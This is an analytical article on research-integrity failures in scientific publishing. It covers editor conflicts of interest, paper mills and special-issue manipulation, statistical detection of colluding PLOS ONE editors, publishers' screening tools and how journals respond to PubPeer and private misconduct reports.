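Editors are supposed to step aside when they have close ties to an author, but many at the Elsevier journal *Science of the Total Environment* did not. By September 2026 the journal had retracted 165 papers that year, most for "suspicious" changes in authorship or editors' conflicts of interest, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026). Associate editors had handled at least 50 of these papers despite having a joint publication in progress with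 the authors or having collaborated with them extensively. The oldest of the papers dated from 2018.

The journal published over 10,000 articles in 2024. In 2026, after the index Web of Science had dropped it, it published fewer than 1,000 by September. *Who is to blame for a journal's recent glut of retractions?* (Ross, 2026, Times Higher Education) asks whether editors who handle hundreds of papers a year can keep watch over such matters, or whether publishers need better systems. Workload is a reasonable excuse for some oversights, since an editor with 300 papers a year and five authors on each would have 1,500 names to consider. But people generally know who they are currently writing a paper with, so workload doesn't explain the oversights of editors who were writing a paper with one of those authors at the time.

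Elsevier could also have looked for the conflicts itself. A reader commenting on a January 2026 Retraction Watch article about another Elsevier case pointed out that the submission system already records every paper's authors and handling editor, so a simple database query would reveal any editor who had handled their own work. Past collaboration is harder to find because someone has to match the names against publication records, but Elsevier has such records in its own index, Scopus.

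Constrinus (a pseudonym), Wu and colleagues note in *Potential Editor–Author Conflicts of Interest* that researchers have paid little to no attention to editors who judge papers by their former co-authors. Elsevier had a warning well before 2026. In April 2024, its journal *Chemosphere* began attaching expressions of concern to more than 60 papers. One of the notices, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Publisher slaps 60 papers in chemistry journal with expressions of concern* (2024), lists unusual changes to the authorship and possible undisclosed conflicts of interest involving both a reviewer and the handling editor.

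### Editors who publish in their own journals

Many editors publish in the journals they edit. In October 2026 another Elsevier journal, *Computers in Biology and Medicine*, retracted 13 papers for suspicious authorship changes and irrelevant citations. Four of them were by a former editor-in-chief, according to Retraction Watch's *Computing journal retracts 13 papers, including four from past EIC* (2026). A colleague can handle an editor-in-chief's manuscript, but must then judge the work of the person who runs the journal.

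Editorials often receive no outside review. The two editors and deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* wrote its retracted editorial and could not explain the faulty references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026). Retraction Watch found that the editorial paraphrased passages from real articles and credited them to invented ones. One passage came from an article by Melanie Baak and colleagues, but the editorial attributed it to a paper that Brendan Cantwell, a higher education researcher, never wrote.

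Nobody has suggested that a paper mill was involved, and a single editorial is weak evidence about how the three editors treat other people's manuscripts. But they decide whether a submission's scholarship is good enough, and if none of them opened the references in an editorial published under their own names, they are unlikely to open the references in a stranger's manuscript.

### Authors who join during review

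Author lists sometimes change between submission and publication for good reasons. A reviewer may ask for another experiment, for example, and the colleague who does it deserves credit. But paper mills also sell places on author lists, and a place on a manuscript that reviewers already like is a safer purchase than a place on one the journal might still reject. Buyers' names therefore tend to be added late, when the editor is checking the revised science rather than the author list.

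The Elsevier journal *Sustainable Energy Technologies and Assessments* retracted six papers from 2022 whose author lists had changed during revision without the editors' approval. The authors had also submitted with fictitious email addresses, which they replaced after acceptance. Retraction Watch cautioned that neither change necessarily indicates foul play, although both can be signs of a paper mill.

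Authors added late were also among the main concerns at *Science of the Total Environment*, according to Ross. A late addition is a reason to doubt the author list, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the study was done. Journals could prevent many false additions with little effort, because a submission system can automatically compare the original and revised author lists and hold the paper until an editor approves the change.

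### Special issues and growth

In a guest-edited special issue, the journal hands most of these decisions to someone it may barely know. Guest editors are usually unpaid and are not on the publisher's staff. The journal's regular editors often approach them, but researchers can also propose an issue themselves, as Social Science Space explains. A member of a dishonest group can therefore apply to be a guest editor, so the group does not need to corrupt an existing editor.

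Special issues also bring in money when authors pay a fee for each published article. A rejected manuscript earns no publication fee, however much work the editors put into it. The mathematicians' working group argues that such fees give journals an incentive "to publish as many articles as possible". A subscription journal gains less from each additional paper.

*Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing*, a Hindawi journal, grew from about 200 papers a year to 2,429 in the first ten months of 2022, largely through special issues that mostly ran to about 200 papers each. In Times Higher Education's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (2022), the sleuth Nick Wise describes one of these issues, on the energy emissions of digital devices, which included papers about table tennis and childhood literacy. An editor who read the table of contents would have noticed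 that these were off topic. The issue's 62 papers cited the same academic in Jordan 139 times, and 51 authors used the same few obscure email domains.

Wise acknowledged that a journal can expand safely if it recruits staff and reviewers to match. But he complained that publishers don't treat rapid growth as a red flag "because it is their business model".

Four years later, when Hindawi's special issues had been notorious for three years, the pattern appeared at a much larger journal. Between June 2026 and early autumn, Elsevier's *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* retracted 120 papers from special issues, citing systematic and coordinated manipulation of peer review. Nearly all had authors at Chinese institutions and dated from 2024 and 2025. The journal published nearly 5,000 articles in 2023, over 9,600 in 2024 and over 10,300 in 2025, according to Retraction Watch's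 *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues*. Elsevier did not answer a question about the increase, but said it had further tightened its checks on guest editors.

A guest editor can also be an author in the same issue. In 2024 the Springer Nature journal *Neural Computing and Applications* retracted 24 of the 26 papers in a 2018 special issue, including one that the guest editor, Zhihan Lv, had co-written. Lv said he had not realised at the time that this was a conflict of interest, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Footprints of a fraudulent system*, which summarises an investigation by *Nature*.

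Growth and fraud clearly go together at some journals, but it is less clear which comes first. A publisher that wants volume may lower its standards and so attract paper mills, or mills may find a weak journal and increase its output on their own. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025), which covers a branch of genetics that mills have targeted heavily, favours a mixture of the two. It found that problematic papers were concentrated in a limited number of journals. Output fell sharply at two of them, which the study attributes to mills losing interest once a journal's reputation suffers. Either way, a publisher can easily see a sudden doubling in a journal's output, and it is a good reason to look at who is accepting the papers.

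### Testing the editors of *PLOS ONE*

Collusion should concentrate bad papers among a few editors, while carelessness and overwork should spread them more or less evenly. Richardson and colleagues could check which pattern *PLOS ONE*'s retractions follow because the journal names the handling editor of each article and lets anyone download the records in bulk, which few journals do.

The records covered 276,956 articles that the journal had published since 2006, which 18,329 editors had accepted. The journal had retracted 702 of them, and readers had commented on 2,241 at PubPeer, usually to report a problem.

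That is about one retraction for every 400 articles. At that rate, an editor who accepted 100 articles would expect about 0.25 retractions, which usually means none and occasionally one. Five or more would happen by chance only six or seven times in a million.

This simple calculation treats every article as equally likely to be retracted, but the retraction rate varied widely from year to year, so editors who happened to serve in a year with many retractions would look suspicious. Richardson and colleagues therefore used a Poisson binomial test, which gives each article its own probability of retraction, based here on its year of publication. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an editor accepted 50 articles in a year when the journal later retracted 0.1 percent of its output, and 50 in a year when it retracted 1 percent. The expected number of retractions is 50 × 0.001 + 50 × 0.01, or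 0.55. The test then gives the probability of at least as many retractions as the editor actually had.

Testing so many editors raises the same problem as the NHANES studies, in which some links look significant by chance. The average editor accepted about 15 articles and had roughly a 4 percent chance of at least one retraction. That is below the usual 5 percent threshold, so a single retraction would flag an ordinary editor, and bad luck alone could flag hundreds. To prevent this, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the editors from the least probable result to the most probable and sets a limit for each rank. The first limit is 0.05 divided by the number of editors, or about three in a million, and the limit rises by that same amount with each rank. The procedure finds the last editor whose probability is within the limit, and flags that editor and everyone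 ranked before them. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the flagged editors should then be false alarms.

The test flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for PubPeer comments. With 22 editors on the first list, the cut-off is a probability of about six in 100,000, so an editor with five retractions in 100 articles would be on it. About one of the 22 would be there by chance.

The researchers then checked whether certain authors' papers went to flagged editors unusually often. They found 21 such authors for the editors flagged for retractions and 18 for those flagged for comments. They could identify only 8.8 percent of authors with certainty, so the true numbers are probably higher.

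The researchers also counted editors whose own submissions had gone unusually often to flagged colleagues, which brought the total to 45. These 45 made up 0.25 percent of the editors and handled 1.3 percent of all articles, but 30.2 percent of the retracted ones. The journal retracted about 212 of the roughly 3,600 articles they handled, or 6 percent, compared with about 0.2 percent of those handled by other editors. Twenty-five of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted.

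A group of editors who served at one journal between 2020 and 2023, and were based at institutions in four countries, sent most of their submissions to one another. The journal has retracted more than half of the articles this group accepted, in nearly identical notices that cite concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review.

*Nature* later used the public records to identify five editors who together had handled 15 percent of *PLOS ONE*'s retracted articles. One of them, the botanist Shahid Farooq, had edited 79 articles, 52 of which the journal retracted. He told *Nature* that he had relied on the reviewers' reports and had no tools for detecting conflicts of interest, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. That explanation is plausible for a few papers but less so for 52.

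### What the editor analysis can prove

Richardson and colleagues ran the same test on the ten Hindawi journals with the most retracted and criticised papers. It flagged 53 editors for retractions, six of them at more than one journal, and 52 for PubPeer comments. They had no editors' names for IEEE's conferences, so they treated each conference as a single editor, reasoning that a small team of organisers usually decides what to accept. Among 19,969 conferences since 2003, the test flagged 84 for retractions, 158 for PubPeer comments and 183 for tortured phrases. At least seven conference series that ran for three years or more were flagged for tortured phrases every year. The researchers expected this if the same organisers stay on from year to year.

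| | Flagged for retractions | Flagged for PubPeer comments |
|---|---|---|
| *PLOS ONE* editors | 22 | 33 |
| Editors at ten Hindawi journals | 53 | 52 |
| IEEE conferences | 84 | 158 |

Some editors may innocently accept more fakes than their colleagues because they work in fields that paper mills target and so receive more of them. The researchers had enough data to examine this only for cell biology, where their conclusions held. They also had no records of rejected manuscripts, so they could not distinguish an editor who accepted ten fakes and rejected a hundred from one who received only ten and accepted them all.

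A second problem is that the test assumes the retractions were independent of one another, and they were not. Once a journal's staff suspect an editor, they check the other papers that editor handled, so one editor may have many retractions partly because staff looked there. This had already happened at *PLOS ONE*. Knowledgespeak reports that the publisher responded to the study by saying it had dealt with these cases before the study came out, by removing editors and retracting articles. The reply defends PLOS's record, but it also means the study partly rediscovered the results of PLOS's own investigation. The PubPeer comments are a partial check because they come from readers and gave similar results, although sleuths also search by editor.

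The way the flagged editors handled each other's papers is better evidence of collusion than the number of retractions, because neither bad luck nor a field full of questionable papers readily explains it. It doesn't reveal a motive, however. Richardson told the journal *Science* that some editors may be taking bribes and that others may just have informal arrangements with colleagues. In a blog post about the study, *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (2025), he disputes the publishers' usual account that such papers get through unnoticed. He argues that mills have fairly open routes into journals, probably with editors' knowing help.

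His argument fits the clusters, but collusion explains less well how bad papers get published in general. In the same data, about 70 percent of *PLOS ONE*'s retracted articles went through editors who were not flagged. Some of those editors may have colluded on a small scale. Given the journal's average retraction rate, the test would flag an editor with 15 articles only after three retractions, so it could easily miss someone who helped a friend once or twice. Many of the others were presumably honest and accepted a bad paper or one with an honest mistake in it.

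PLOS was also easy to study because it is unusually open, and other publishers have little incentive to be as open. Wiley has since stopped offering the bulk download of Hindawi articles that the researchers used. Outsiders cannot run the test on most journals, though any publisher could run it on its own records.

### The checks publishers have added

Publishers reply that the system described above is out of date. Many now have research integrity teams that screen submissions and investigate suspected misconduct so that volunteer editors do not have to. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report for the main trade association of scientific publishers, reports that these teams typically began with two or three people and now exceed 100 at some of the larger companies. Chris Graf, the director of Springer Nature's team, said in Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts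 to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026) that it has 55 members and has tripled in size in recent years.

One publisher in the STM report screens manuscripts at submission, at revision and before acceptance. Its software verifies identities, looks for duplicated images and machine-written text, checks the authors and references for past retractions, and monitors the reviews. The checks are repeated because some warning signs appear only later. Authors may be added at revision, and nobody can judge whether the peer review was genuine until the reviews are written.

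Another publisher set up a group of auditors in 2021 to look for patterns across journals, where a ring of editors or a batch of mill papers becomes visible. A third noticed a surge of hasty papers based on public datasets, much like the formulaic NHANES studies, and wrote a policy that let it reject the weakest before review. Hoch and Chenette's *Sustainable Approaches to Upholding High Integrity Standards* describes a similar shift towards prevention at *PLOS ONE*, where paper mill and poor-quality submissions have risen sharply since 2021.

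A paper mill can send the same manuscript to several publishers, and none of them would notice on its own. In 2022 STM therefore launched the Integrity Hub, a shared service that runs submissions through screening tools and passes any warnings to the publisher, which makes its own decision. The tools detect, among other problems, manuscripts submitted to more than one journal at once. Elsevier and Springer Nature have contributed software, and smaller publishers can use tools they could not build themselves. The Hub handled over 20,000 submissions a month in May 2024, 125,000 in September 2025 and 200,000 in June 2026, when more than 50 publishers were using it.

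These changes directly address several of the weak points, but the evidence that they work comes almost entirely from the publishers. The STM report, commissioned by a committee that Graf chairs, draws on interviews with 18 experts at 13 organisations, and its examples are anonymous. It acknowledges that false alarms remain a problem, because a sensitive tool can produce more flags than staff can examine, but it does not give a rate.

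### What a thousand interceptions a month are worth

The figure publishers cite most often is that the Hub's users intercept about 1,000 suspected paper mill submissions every month. It is based on the participating publishers' estimates, as AIP Publishing, a Hub member, explains. STM reported the same figure in September 2025 (STM, 2025) and June 2026 (STM, 2026), although the Hub was by then screening 60 percent more manuscripts. Mills may have learned to avoid detection, or the new members may receive few fakes. But the June fact sheet still dates the publishers' data to September 2025, so the most likely explanation is that STM updated some of the numbers and not this one.

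Nobody knows how many mill papers the publishers receive, so it is unclear whether 1,000 is a lot. The table below shows the share of mill papers caught among 200,000 submissions at different assumed rates of mill papers, if all the intercepted papers were fakes.

| Mill papers as a share of submissions | Mill papers a month | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 1,000 | 100 percent |
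| 3 percent | 6,000 | 17 percent |
| One in seven | about 28,600 | 3.5 percent |

The 3 percent is the estimate for published biomedical papers mentioned earlier, and one in seven is the highest estimate publishers have given for their own submissions. Both come from places where mills are active, so the true average across all fields could be lower. Editors also reject many fakes because they are poor papers, without recording them as mill products. The last row therefore does not mean that 96 percent of fakes reach print. But the same 1,000 interceptions could result from near-perfect screening or from very little screening, so the number is not evidence for either.

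Authors can also submit an intercepted paper to another journal. In 2025 Retraction Watch reported that a manuscript one journal had rejected for its use of AI later appeared almost unchanged in another, *World of Media*. The Hub can spot a resubmission only if both journals use it, and most of the world's thousands of publishers do not. In an update to its report, STM counts 6.3 million papers published in 2025, or about 525,000 a month. The Hub's 200,000 submissions a month would be less than 40 percent of all submissions even if journals accepted everything they received. Because journals reject a large proportion, the Hub's actual share must be considerably smaller.

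The *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* is a rare case where a publisher's search can be compared with someone else's. Fabian Wittmers, a postdoctoral researcher at Oregon State University, had reported 352 articles to the journal since April 2025. Of these, only one was among the 120 that Elsevier retracted for manipulated review, and the journal had retracted 11 others for different reasons, according to Retraction Watch.

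Ecologists use overlaps of this kind to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, catch a second lot, and count how many carry a mark. A small overlap implies a large population. Applied to the journal, the method gives 120 × 352 ÷ 1, or about 42,000 bad papers, twice as many as the journal published in 2024 and 2025 together. This result is absurd because the two searches were not sampling the same kind of paper. Elsevier followed the manipulated reviews in its special issues, while Wittmers was evidently finding other faults, and some of the papers he reported may turn out to be sound. Adding the two lists would still not give the total, because a fake with a plausible review and no visible fault would be on neither.

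A publisher could estimate its miss rate by drawing a few hundred accepted papers at random, asking authors for their raw data and laboratory records, and checking the reviewers' identities. This would be slow and would annoy honest authors, and publishers have an obvious reason not to want the result. The STM report gives figures for papers screened and stopped, but no estimate of how many got through.

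## How readers raise concerns after publication

Readers find many of the questionable papers that get past a journal's checks. Some of these readers are researchers who try to build on the work and discover that it makes no sense. Others are sleuths, who search published papers for signs of fraud or error. Neither group can retract a paper, so they have to raise their concerns with someone who can, either privately or in public.

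### The available channels

| Channel | Who can post | Who decides what appears | Do the authors hear of it? | Must the journal answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubPeer | Anyone, named or anonymous | PubPeer's moderators | Yes, PubPeer sends them an alert | No |
| Letter to the editor | Anyone, almost always under their own name | The journal's editor | Usually, and the journal often invites a reply | Only with a decision on whether to publish the letter |
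| Comments on the journal's site | Usually registered users | The journal's staff | Depends on the journal | No |
| Blog or social media | Anyone | The blogger or the platform | Only if someone tells them | No |
| Private email to the journal | Anyone | Nobody, because the message stays private | When the journal contacts them | COPE expects its members to investigate, but sets no deadline |

Readers traditionally raise concerns through letters to the journal. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* examined 58 critiques of 39 articles, of which 44 were letters, 13 were web comments and one was a commentary. Only one critic was anonymous. Half the critiques were behind a paywall, including seven about articles that were free to read.

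Letters to the journal suit disputes about methods, because the authors can reply in print. They are less suitable for reporting fraud, since the editor who accepted the paper may also decide whether to publish the letter. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop and her colleague Anna Abalkina once submitted a manuscript about six suspicious papers to the journal that had published them, partly to test its editor. The editor rejected it for "superficial analysis", according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, but the journal later retracted all six papers.

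A private email to the journal spares innocent authors a public accusation, but other readers get no warning, and nobody else can tell whether the journal has responded. In *A randomised investigation of journal responses to academic and journalist enquiry*, either academics or a journalist asked 12 journals about possible misconduct in 23 published reports of clinical trials. Ten journals replied, after a median of 21 days, and eight said they were investigating. Three said they would follow up, but none did within five months.

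Blogs have room for a long argument and can reach people outside a field, but STM acknowledges that publishers find blogs and social media hard to follow systematically. PubPeer has the advantage of covering papers from every publisher, so a reader can compare comments on papers in different journals.

### Why PubPeer outlasted PubMed Commons

From 2013 the US National Institutes of Health ran a rival to PubPeer called PubMed Commons, where comments appeared directly below a paper's entry in the PubMed index. Only people with a paper in PubMed could comment, and they had to use their real names. The agency closed the service in early 2018 because so few people used it. Readers had commented on about 6,000 of the 28 million articles in the index.

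PubPeer's founders, who were anonymous, launched the site in 2012 for open discussion of the literature. Yandell reports in *Concerns Raised Online Linger* that they were surprised by how many posts reported apparently serious problems. By February 2024, people had commented on 105,325 papers, not counting automated comments.

PubMed Commons was more prominent than PubPeer, so a lack of visibility does not explain its failure. Its rule that commenters use their real names is a more likely reason. A junior researcher who signs a criticism of a senior colleague may later need that person's approval for a grant or a job. But anonymity cannot fully explain the difference, because well-known sleuths such as René Aquarius post on PubPeer under their own names. PubMed Commons also excluded anyone who had not published in biomedicine, and its commenters may have seen little result. In the forum thread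 *New feature aims to draw journals into post-publication comments on PubPeer* (Andy, 2017), one user praised the many criticisms of chronic fatigue syndrome papers on PubMed Commons, but had never seen a researcher respond to any of them.

### What happens to a PubPeer comment

A PubPeer commenter recently reported that a study of football players' ages in the Polish journal *Biology of Sport* cited 16 works that did not exist. The commenter also said that four other references pointed to real papers but gave invented details, such as titles or page numbers. Anyone can check these claims, so they fit PubPeer's guidelines, which allow only "Facts, logic and publicly verifiable information". The guidelines exclude rumours that an author cheated.

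According to PubPeer, moderators enforce these rules but do not judge whether a comment is scientifically correct. The site alerts the authors, who can reply below the comment. Sometimes a reply settles the matter. In one exchange in Retraction Watch's *PubPeer selections* (2015), the authors replied that the journal had already agreed to publish a corrected figure.

Other replies leave the concern unresolved. In October 2025 an author of a 2009 melanoma study guaranteed on PubPeer that all its western blots, which are images of protein bands, were unique, but pointed out that the paper was 16 years old. *Schneider Shorts 17.10.2025* (2025), a post on For Better Science, a blog that campaigns fiercely against research fraud, quotes the reply. The author may be right, but readers cannot confirm it without the original images, and few laboratories keep those indefinitely.

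Publishers can also learn of comments through a dashboard that PubPeer offers for their journals, and some use browser plug-ins that mark papers with comments. One publisher told STM that "a comment raised is an allegation worth investigating", whether or not it is anonymous. If a publisher's staff agree, they open an inquiry and contact the authors, but PubPeer cannot require the publisher to do so.

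At *Biology of Sport*, the author was the journal's editor-in-chief, so a reader's alert to the journal might have gone to him. The journal agreed to correct his papers after a reporter asked about them, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*. The editor denied using AI.

### How comments on single papers reveal a batch

Unlike an invented reference, a copied image connects at least two papers. In November 2026 the *Journal of Cellular Biochemistry* retracted a 2019 study of erectile dysfunction in diabetic rats. The journal's stated reason was that the study's images appear in "many different articles by different author groups". Aquarius, a biomedical researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, had posted a picture on PubPeer showing the matching western blots side by side. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Electrophoresis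 porn’* (2026), images from the study appear in 23 unrelated papers, on subjects including breast cancer, osteoporosis and brain tumours.

Richardson and colleagues used thousands of PubPeer reports to build a network linking papers that share images. Two papers with no image in common can belong to the same group if each shares an image with a third.

A few mistaken comments could join unrelated groups. The researchers therefore drew five links at random from each group and discarded the group if any of the five was not a duplication between articles. If half of a group's links were wrong, this check would discard the group about 97 percent of the time. But if only one link in 20 was wrong, the group would pass about three times in four, so the network probably contains some false links.

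The researchers also excluded groups of fewer than 30 articles. That left 2,213 articles in 20 groups, linked by 4,188 reported duplications. The largest group had 622 articles. By early 2024, journals had retracted only 34.1 percent of the 2,213 articles.

Richardson and colleagues take a duplicated image to mean that a study did not happen as described. This is too strict for some papers, because an honest laboratory's paper would also be in the network of shared images if a paper mill had copied an image from it. But honest papers whose images were copied should be scattered across years and publishers. The papers in nearly every cluster aren't spread out like this, so most of them are unlikely to be victims of copying.

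References and names can also link papers, though less reliably. Elle O'Brien and two colleagues noticed that the fake preprint plagiarising their work cited many irrelevant papers, and that one researcher benefited most from these citations. They then found that all but four of the 91 citations to one of that researcher's papers came from preprint servers, according to The Scientist's *Fake authors, real citations*. This suggests that somebody was producing preprints to inflate citation counts, but the researcher who benefited may not have arranged them.

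Undark's *In a Tipster's Note, a View of Science Publishing's Achilles Heel* (2023) reports another case, in which emails from an apparent insider described a scheme to place papers in special issues. Nick Wise followed up the names in the emails and linked them to at least 60 journal issues, which contained hundreds and possibly thousands of articles. An insider can reveal connections that leave no trace in the papers, but readers cannot verify an insider's account as easily as they can verify a duplicated image.

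### How often journals act

The clearest comparison of public and private criticism, now more than a decade old, comes from Paul Brookes, a biologist who ran an anonymous blog about suspicious images until legal threats led him to close it in January 2013. He then compared papers whose problems had appeared online with papers whose problems had stayed private. Journals had corrected or retracted 23 percent of the 274 publicised papers but only 3.1 percent of the others, according to Else in *Online exposure ‘leads to higher research paper correction rate’*. In *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature*, Brookes describes this sevenfold difference as a correlation. He had not assigned papers to the two groups at random, so bloggers may have publicised the most obvious cases first.

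Later studies of public comments found broadly similar rates. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a 2023 study which found that journals had corrected 21.5 percent of more than 17,000 publications with PubPeer comments. Not every comment calls for a correction, so the ideal rate is below 100 percent.

*High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) began as a review of treatments for brain injury after a type of stroke. The researchers became suspicious because hundreds of compounds seemed to work in animals but none worked in patients. With the help of software that compares figures with 75 million published images, they identified problems in 243 of 608 articles. Nobody had previously flagged 231 of the 243.

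They reported the problems on PubPeer and to the journals. By the end of July 2025, journals had acted on 35 percent of the 243 articles, correcting 55, retracting 19 and attaching a warning to 12, though some reports were only days old. Nine of the 55 corrected articles still had faults.

The largest recent study of private reports is *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, by Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025). Between 2017 and 2024, they emailed journals about 891 papers they considered untrustworthy, and sent reminders if they heard nothing for six months. The journals had reached a decision on 263 of the papers. They retracted 152, published expressions of concern about 75, corrected six and took no action on 30.

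| Papers reported | How readers reported them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 274 (Brookes) | Online | 23 percent corrected or retracted |
| 2,213 (Richardson and colleagues) | PubPeer | 34 percent retracted |
| 243 (Aquarius and colleagues) | PubPeer and directly to journals | 35 percent corrected, retracted or marked with a warning |
| 891 (Shivantha and colleagues) | Email to journals | 26 percent corrected, retracted or marked with a warning |

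The channels cannot be ranked from this table, because the papers had different faults and the journals had different amounts of time to respond. In each case, though, most of the papers were still unchanged when the researchers counted them.

According to Retraction Watch, PubPeer published figures in November 2026 showing that 20,784 papers had comments on the site before they were retracted, about 35 percent of all retractions since its launch. In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (deevybee, 2026), Bishop, who blogs under that name, looked at 800 retracted or withdrawn papers with at least 100 citations each. She had expected 10 to 20 percent to have earlier comments, but found that 58 percent did.

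An earlier comment did not necessarily cause the retraction, since the journal may already have been investigating. But PubPeer has comments on only a tiny fraction of all papers, so 58 percent is far more than chance would produce. Either the comments prompt many retractions or commenters are good at spotting papers that journals will later retract. *PubPeer and Self-Correction of Science* (2023) cites a study by Bordignon that points to the first explanation. The study found that PubPeer comments contribute more to correction than critical citations in other papers do.

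### How long it takes

The median time from the first PubPeer comment to retraction is 10 months, while Shivantha and colleagues report a median of 38 months for their emails. These figures do not show that journals respond faster to PubPeer comments, because the PubPeer figure covers only retracted papers. Suppose a reader reports ten papers, and the journal retracts three of them after 5, 10 and 15 months but leaves the other seven unresolved for three years. The median time to retraction would be 10 months, even though most of the reports had waited three years.

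Shivantha and colleagues used Kaplan–Meier estimation, which includes the unresolved cases. It calculates the share of open cases that journals decide at each point in time, and uses these shares to estimate when half of all cases will have an outcome. The estimate assumes that newer reports will progress like older ones. That seems reasonable here, because 26 percent of the reports from 2020 were still open in April 2024, compared with 78 percent of those from 2022. Journals decided only 13 percent of cases within a year, although a committee of the British parliament had recommended two months.

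Some publishers were much quicker than others. Karger decided seven of nine cases, with a median of seven months, while Termedia decided none of 11. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* found similar differences in its field, where many journals retract few of their papers that have PubPeer comments. Slow responses therefore partly reflect publishers' choices about staff and priorities, not only the difficulty of the cases.

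Sleuths also complain that journals don't tell them what is happening. Aquarius and colleagues often heard nothing about a decision on papers they had reported. In August 2026 Elsevier said it would "soon" investigate two papers co-written by the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini. Two critics had formally asked for retractions more than a year earlier, and two institutions had found Macchiarini guilty of misconduct in related work nearly a decade before, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier to ‘soon investigate’ two Macchiarini papers* (2026). Publishers told STM that complex cases can take years and that legal and privacy rules limit what they can disclose. Those rules may justify silence about the evidence, but they do not explain why an investigation would take a year to begin.

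Researchers know less about how often authors respond. Replies are hard to count on PubPeer because authors or moderators sometimes remove them. Retraction Watch reported that one research group tried to survey nearly 100,000 authors, more than 10,000 of whom had papers with PubPeer comments, but fewer than 1 percent answered. People with strong feelings about PubPeer were probably the most likely to answer, so the survey is a poor guide to authors in general.

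### The case of *Bioengineered*

Taylor & Francis and outside readers both looked for paper mill products in the publisher's journal *Bioengineered*. In early 2021 the publisher's staff noticed a surge of submissions and repeated requests to change author lists, including on papers already accepted. They began to examine hundreds of papers. The journal started to ask authors for raw data, and trained staff checked each manuscript before review. In *Dealing with the perils of "paper mills"*, an interview Taylor & Francis published in 2023, Todd Hummel, a publishing director at the company, said the "historical issues are under control".

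Aquarius and several other sleuths disagreed. In March 2025 they posted an analysis of about 900 articles that *Bioengineered* had published between 2010 and 2023. A quarter of the articles showed signs of duplicated or manipulated images, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. The sleuths accepted that the new checks seemed to have stopped most new papers from paper mills, but pointed to "a backlog of contaminated articles". The journal later published their analysis.

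By early May 2025 the journal had retracted 86 papers since the start of 2022, and hundreds more carried a notice that they were under investigation. Twelve of its latest retraction notices cited serious concerns about the data, and according to 11 of them the authors had not supplied original data when asked. Web of Science had dropped the journal in April after a year's warning, without revealing which criteria the journal had failed. Aquarius called the decision "strange" after the publisher had had a year to act, and asked what the publisher had missed, according to Retraction Watch's *Web of Science delists bioengineering journal in wake of paper mill cleanup* (2025).

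In July 2025 Taylor & Francis stopped accepting new submissions to *Bioengineered* to concentrate on the investigation. It announced that it had put notices on more than 1,000 articles. According to Retraction Watch's *Exclusive: Journal bans drug safety database papers*, these notices are pop-ups that appear only on the publisher's website. A researcher who finds one of the articles through a database may therefore not see the warning. The 119 retractions came in October 2026, more than five years after the publisher first became suspicious.

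Taylor & Francis noticed the problem before the sleuths did, using submission records that readers cannot see. The sleuths' analysis flagged about a quarter of 900 articles, or roughly 225, so the publisher's list of more than 1,000 must include many others. But for four years the publisher was better at keeping out new fakes than at dealing with those it had already published, and the analysis made the size of that backlog public. The sleuths' influence is hard to separate from that of Web of Science, which had put the journal on notice long before the analysis appeared and removed it a few weeks afterwards.

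### Anonymity and public accusation

Anonymity protects commenters who could lose a job or a grant for criticising a colleague, but it also lets people make accusations without risking their own reputations. In 2015, one PubPeer user argued that people who raise issues "need to be accountable for their posts", in an exchange that Retraction Watch highlighted.

How much anonymity matters depends on the evidence. Readers can judge a comment that shows two identical images without knowing who posted it, but if a comment alleges that an author bought a paper, they need to know how the commenter found out. PubPeer requires comments to contain verifiable information, a rule meant to exclude the second kind. Bishop checked all 345 comments about UK universities' papers from a two-year period and found that every one complied with the site's guidelines. Moderators had presumably already removed those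 that did not, so this is evidence that moderation works, not that commenters are always restrained.

A comment can follow the rules and still be wrong. Aquarius and colleagues initially suspected 250 articles but cleared seven after contacting editors and authors or looking more closely. Journals that answered Shivantha and colleagues took no action in 11 percent of the cases they decided. In both studies, trained researchers checked the papers before reporting them, so hastier commenters probably make more mistakes. Software can multiply such errors. Some psychologists objected when statcheck, a program that recalculates statistical results, posted comments on PubPeer without anyone reading the papers first.

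The journal editor Dan Bolnick, quoted in *A cloud hangs over the paper in question*, objects more broadly that PubPeer bypasses the journal and the independent experts it would normally consult, so he urges people with serious concerns to go to the journal. He also complains that editors have to pay to reply on PubPeer, even to say that they are looking into a comment. Publishers similarly told STM that public criticism can harm authors whom an inquiry later clears.

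Bolnick's advice would be more persuasive if journals handled private reports promptly. While a journal spends three years on a complaint, doctors and researchers keep relying on the paper. If journals more often published the early expressions of concern that COPE recommends for long inquiries, sleuths would have less reason to go public first.

Editors may also learn of a public accusation late. For Better Science's *Schneider Shorts 18.08.2023* (2023) includes one editor's account of such a case. A sleuth had criticised one of his guest editors on a website, but the editor did not know the site existed until a board member told him. He then questioned the guest editor, who denied the charges, and concluded that the sleuth was wrong to suspect the man of inflating his own citations. A sleuth avoids this delay by also sending the evidence to the journal, as Aquarius does.

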